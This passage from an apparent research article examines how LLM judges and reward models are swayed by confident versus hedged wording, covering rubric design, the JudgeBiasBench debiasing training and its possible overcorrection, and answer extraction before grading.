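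| Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|
| I always take initiative when I see a problem in the workplace. | I try to take initiative when I see a problem in the workplace. |
| I know how to use Python and SQL to analyze datasets. | I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL to analyze datasets. |

Someone who says they are "fairly comfortable" with Python is claiming less skill than someone who says they know how to use it. Under the prompt's instructions, the judge should not penalize hedging unless it changes the meaning, but the judge would learn from the examples to overlook such changes. A judge that followed the examples closely might give equal scores to candidates who had described different levels of skill.

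The instruction to rate equally strong answers the same is also hard to follow. The judge sees only one version, hedged or direct, so it has to estimate how it would have rated the other. In pairwise comparison, it could apply the instruction directly and declare a tie.

The remark about complexity has the opposite risk, that the judge will rate a hedged answer more highly even when the candidate hedges out of habit. To detect this, a researcher would need to know whether the gap closed because hedged scores rose, because confident scores fell, or because the judge stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

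### Why a better-sounding prompt needs its own test

A rubric could also have the judge score correctness and confidence separately, or reward hedges that fit the evidence. But separate scores do not guarantee that tone will affect only the confidence score. In the studies by Macharla Vasu and colleagues and by Tapwal and colleagues, judges that scored several criteria still favoured confident wording.

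Rewarding apt hedging is harder still, because even with an answer key, a single answer doesn't show how sure the speaker should have been.

On other tasks, sensible instructions can make models perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) compared five prompts for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on tasks such as extracting data and answering questions with citations. Stricter output instructions helped both models extract data, but adding general rules to the user's prompt reduced Qwen's successes on the citation task from 26 of 30 cases to 9. The cases were expanded from a smaller set written by hand, so they are not fully independent. The experiment also tested the models as assistants, not as judges of hedged text, so it can't show how well a particular rubric would work.

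*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared remedies for judges, including a five-criteria rubric and step-by-step reasoning, but it measured "style" as a preference for markdown formatting over plain prose, not for confident wording.

### Training on confident wrong answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also tried to train the biases out of judges. They show a judge many bad responses that have the misleading feature, so that it learns not to give higher scores for that feature.

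They began with ordinary preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same instruction. GPT-4o then wrote more bad responses that sounded plausible, contained a subtle error and emphasized a feature such as length, flattery or assertiveness. In one example, the user asks for "2 plus 2 but spooky", and the assertive bad response says the answer is "undoubtedly" 666. GPT-4o also checked that the original better response was still better than the new bad one, which removed 11.9% of the generated examples.

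Two doctoral students checked a small sample of the remaining training examples. Of the 14 meant to be assertive, 12 had the intended tone, and in 13 the originally better response was still better.

The rest of the method depends on the type of judge. For a judge that writes out its verdicts:

1. GPT-4o writes sample reasoning for 100 examples of each bias, and the judge learns to imitate it.
2. The judge then writes several judgments for each pair.
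3. A judgment earns 1 point if it picks the better response and 0 if it doesn't, with half a point off for the wrong format.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring judgments more likely.

Reward models need a different procedure. The researchers used a contrastive loss, which compares the better response with all the bad ones at once:

loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))]

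Here s₊ is the score of the better response, the sum runs over the scores sᵢ of the bad ones, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose the better response scores 2.0, an ordinary bad one scores 1.0 and a confident bad one scores 1.5. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the confident bad response drops to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes down the scores of confident bad responses.

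The table shows the results for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B. "Altered" pairs are those in which the researchers had added a misleading feature.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Prompted judge | Ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Prompted judge | With added bad responses | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
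| Reward model | Ordinary pairs only | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Reward model | With added bad responses | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Training on ordinary pairs alone lowered the prompted judge's rate by about 6 points, and including the added responses lowered it by about 10 more. In the reward model, the added responses lowered the rate by 18 points, with the same loss function in both rows.

The added responses made the prompted judge modestly less accurate on four general tests of judging ability. It agreed with the known preferences 0.7 to 3.7 points less often than the judge trained on ordinary pairs, but it still did better than the untrained judge on all four tests.

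These rates combine all the biases tested. Qwen2.5-7B's rate for assertiveness alone was 23.3% before training, but the researchers don't report a separate rate after training. It probably fell, given the overall improvement, but by an unknown amount.

### Did the judges learn to penalize confidence?

After the training, both judges did better on the altered pairs than on the original ones. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, scoring 83.7% on altered pairs and 77.2% on original ones. This is odd because the alterations are meant to mislead the judge, and a judge that ignored them should do about equally well on both.

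One possible explanation is that the training overcorrected. In the assertiveness examples, the confident response GPT-4o added is always a bad one, so a judge can earn a higher reward by learning that confident responses are worse, without checking what they claim. The test can't detect this shortcut because the more assertive response is also always the worse one in its assertiveness pairs. A judge that always picked the less confident response would have perfect accuracy on these altered pairs and a bias sensitivity rate of zero.

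The direction of the changed verdicts fits this explanation. Before training, the alterations turned 886 of the prompted judge's verdicts from right to wrong and 416 from wrong to right. After training, the alterations corrected more verdicts than they spoiled, with roughly 350 going from right to wrong and 590 from wrong to right (calculated from the published rates).

The altered pairs are probably not much easier than the originals, because all 18 judges that the researchers tested without this training, including the most robust ones, did worse on the altered pairs. The altered pairs could still be somewhat easier, because of Gemini-2.5-Pro's screening or because some rewrites made the better response clearer.

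Even if the training overshot, the judges may not have learned to penalize confidence. The prompted judge's results include pairs presented with a false claim, such as that most people prefer the worse response, and the judge could have learned to do the opposite of what such claims suggest. The reward models' tests leave out those pairs and still show the pattern, which suggests that the cause is in the responses themselves. But the responses' features include length, formatting and flattery as well as assertiveness, so a penalty for confidence remains an inference.

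Zhou, Huang and colleagues warn that adding too many bad responses can make a judge overfit to the biased features. When they added more, performance on some general tests dropped. They don't discuss the gap between altered and original pairs.

One of the mixtures tested suggests that the bias sensitivity rate is a poor guide to choosing a judge here. With one added pair for every two ordinary ones, the prompted judge scored 76.0% on original pairs and 76.2% on altered ones. About 520 verdicts switched from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, so the judge was close to neutral by that measure. But its bias sensitivity rate was 15.1%, which makes it look worse than the judge with one added pair for every four ordinary ones, whose rate was 10.8%. The rate counts only switches from right to wrong, so a judge can overcorrect without raising it. The results for larger shares of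 added pairs don't follow a steady trend, so this near balance may be partly luck.

A test with the confidence reversed would settle the question. Researchers would make the better response confident and the worse one hesitant, then compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy on the original pairs:

| The judge | Worse response made confident | Better response made confident |
|---|---|---|
| Favors confidence | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
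| Ignores confidence | Same accuracy | Same accuracy |
| Penalizes confidence | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |

JudgeBiasBench covers only the middle column.

The same idea could improve training. If confident wording appeared equally often in good and bad responses, a judge could not learn to treat it as a sign of quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, that uses reinforcement learning to stop such features from predicting the verdict. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M training also includes confident and unconfident versions of both good and bad responses, but it teaches the reward model to match confidence to quality rather than to ignore confidence.

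Overcorrecting would matter most in reward models, because a chatbot trained with one that penalizes confidence would learn to hedge even well-supported answers.

### Removing the markers before grading

Another approach is to delete hedges and certainty phrases before the judge sees the text. EMBER's neutral versions show roughly how much perfect deletion could achieve. GPT-4o would regain the 19 points it lost on GPT-4's correct answers, and Llama-3-70B would regain the 16.5 points it lost on pairs where only the correct output is hedged.

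In practice, deleting a phrase can change what the text claims, as these invented examples show:

| Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Same answer |
| It seems unlikely that the capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | A denial becomes a correct answer |
| I don't know if the capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | A non-answer becomes a correct answer |

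Removing certainty words can also affect scores in other ways. When automatic rules deleted certainty words that had been added to research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered more scores than it raised. A language model might delete the words more smoothly than fixed rules would, but it might also correct other mistakes.

Extracting the answer is safer than editing the sentence. One model would read the full response and fill in two fields, such as "answer: Canberra" and "confidence: low", or "answer: none" if the response doesn't commit to an answer. The judge would compare only the first field with the answer key. The second could still be used to measure calibration over many answers, which would be impossible if the hedges were deleted.

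Neither version is suitable for grading whether arguments are sound. If the evidence supports only "the city should probably lower the limit", deleting "probably" gives the judge a stronger claim than the author made, and the judge may then mark the author down for overclaiming.

### A sample rubric

The following rubric is for short factual answers with an answer key:

1. Write down the answer that the response commits to. If it denies the answer it mentions, leaves a choice between several or gives none, write "none".
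2. Quote the words that contain the answer.
3. Compare the answer with the key and mark it correct or incorrect. Do not change the mark because of phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am certain".
4. In a separate run, rate how confident the response sounds as low, medium or high. Do not combine this rating with the mark.

The rubric as a whole is untested, but some of its parts resemble instructions that researchers have tried:

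| Part | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the answer first | EMBER's human graders checked whether each answer matched the key | Hedges barely changed their accuracy, but these were people, not models |
| Quote the relevant words | Tapwal and colleagues had judges take notes with quoted evidence when comparing summaries | Assertive wording had little effect, but the judges declared many ties |
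| Ignore the markers | EMBER's warning and the prompts in the hiring study | Little change from the warning, mixed results in the hiring study |
| Rate confidence separately | Judges of research papers scored several criteria at once | Hedging lowered the scores for soundness, significance and evidence |

Step 4 uses a separate run because of the last result. A judge that has just described a response as unsure may let that impression affect the score.
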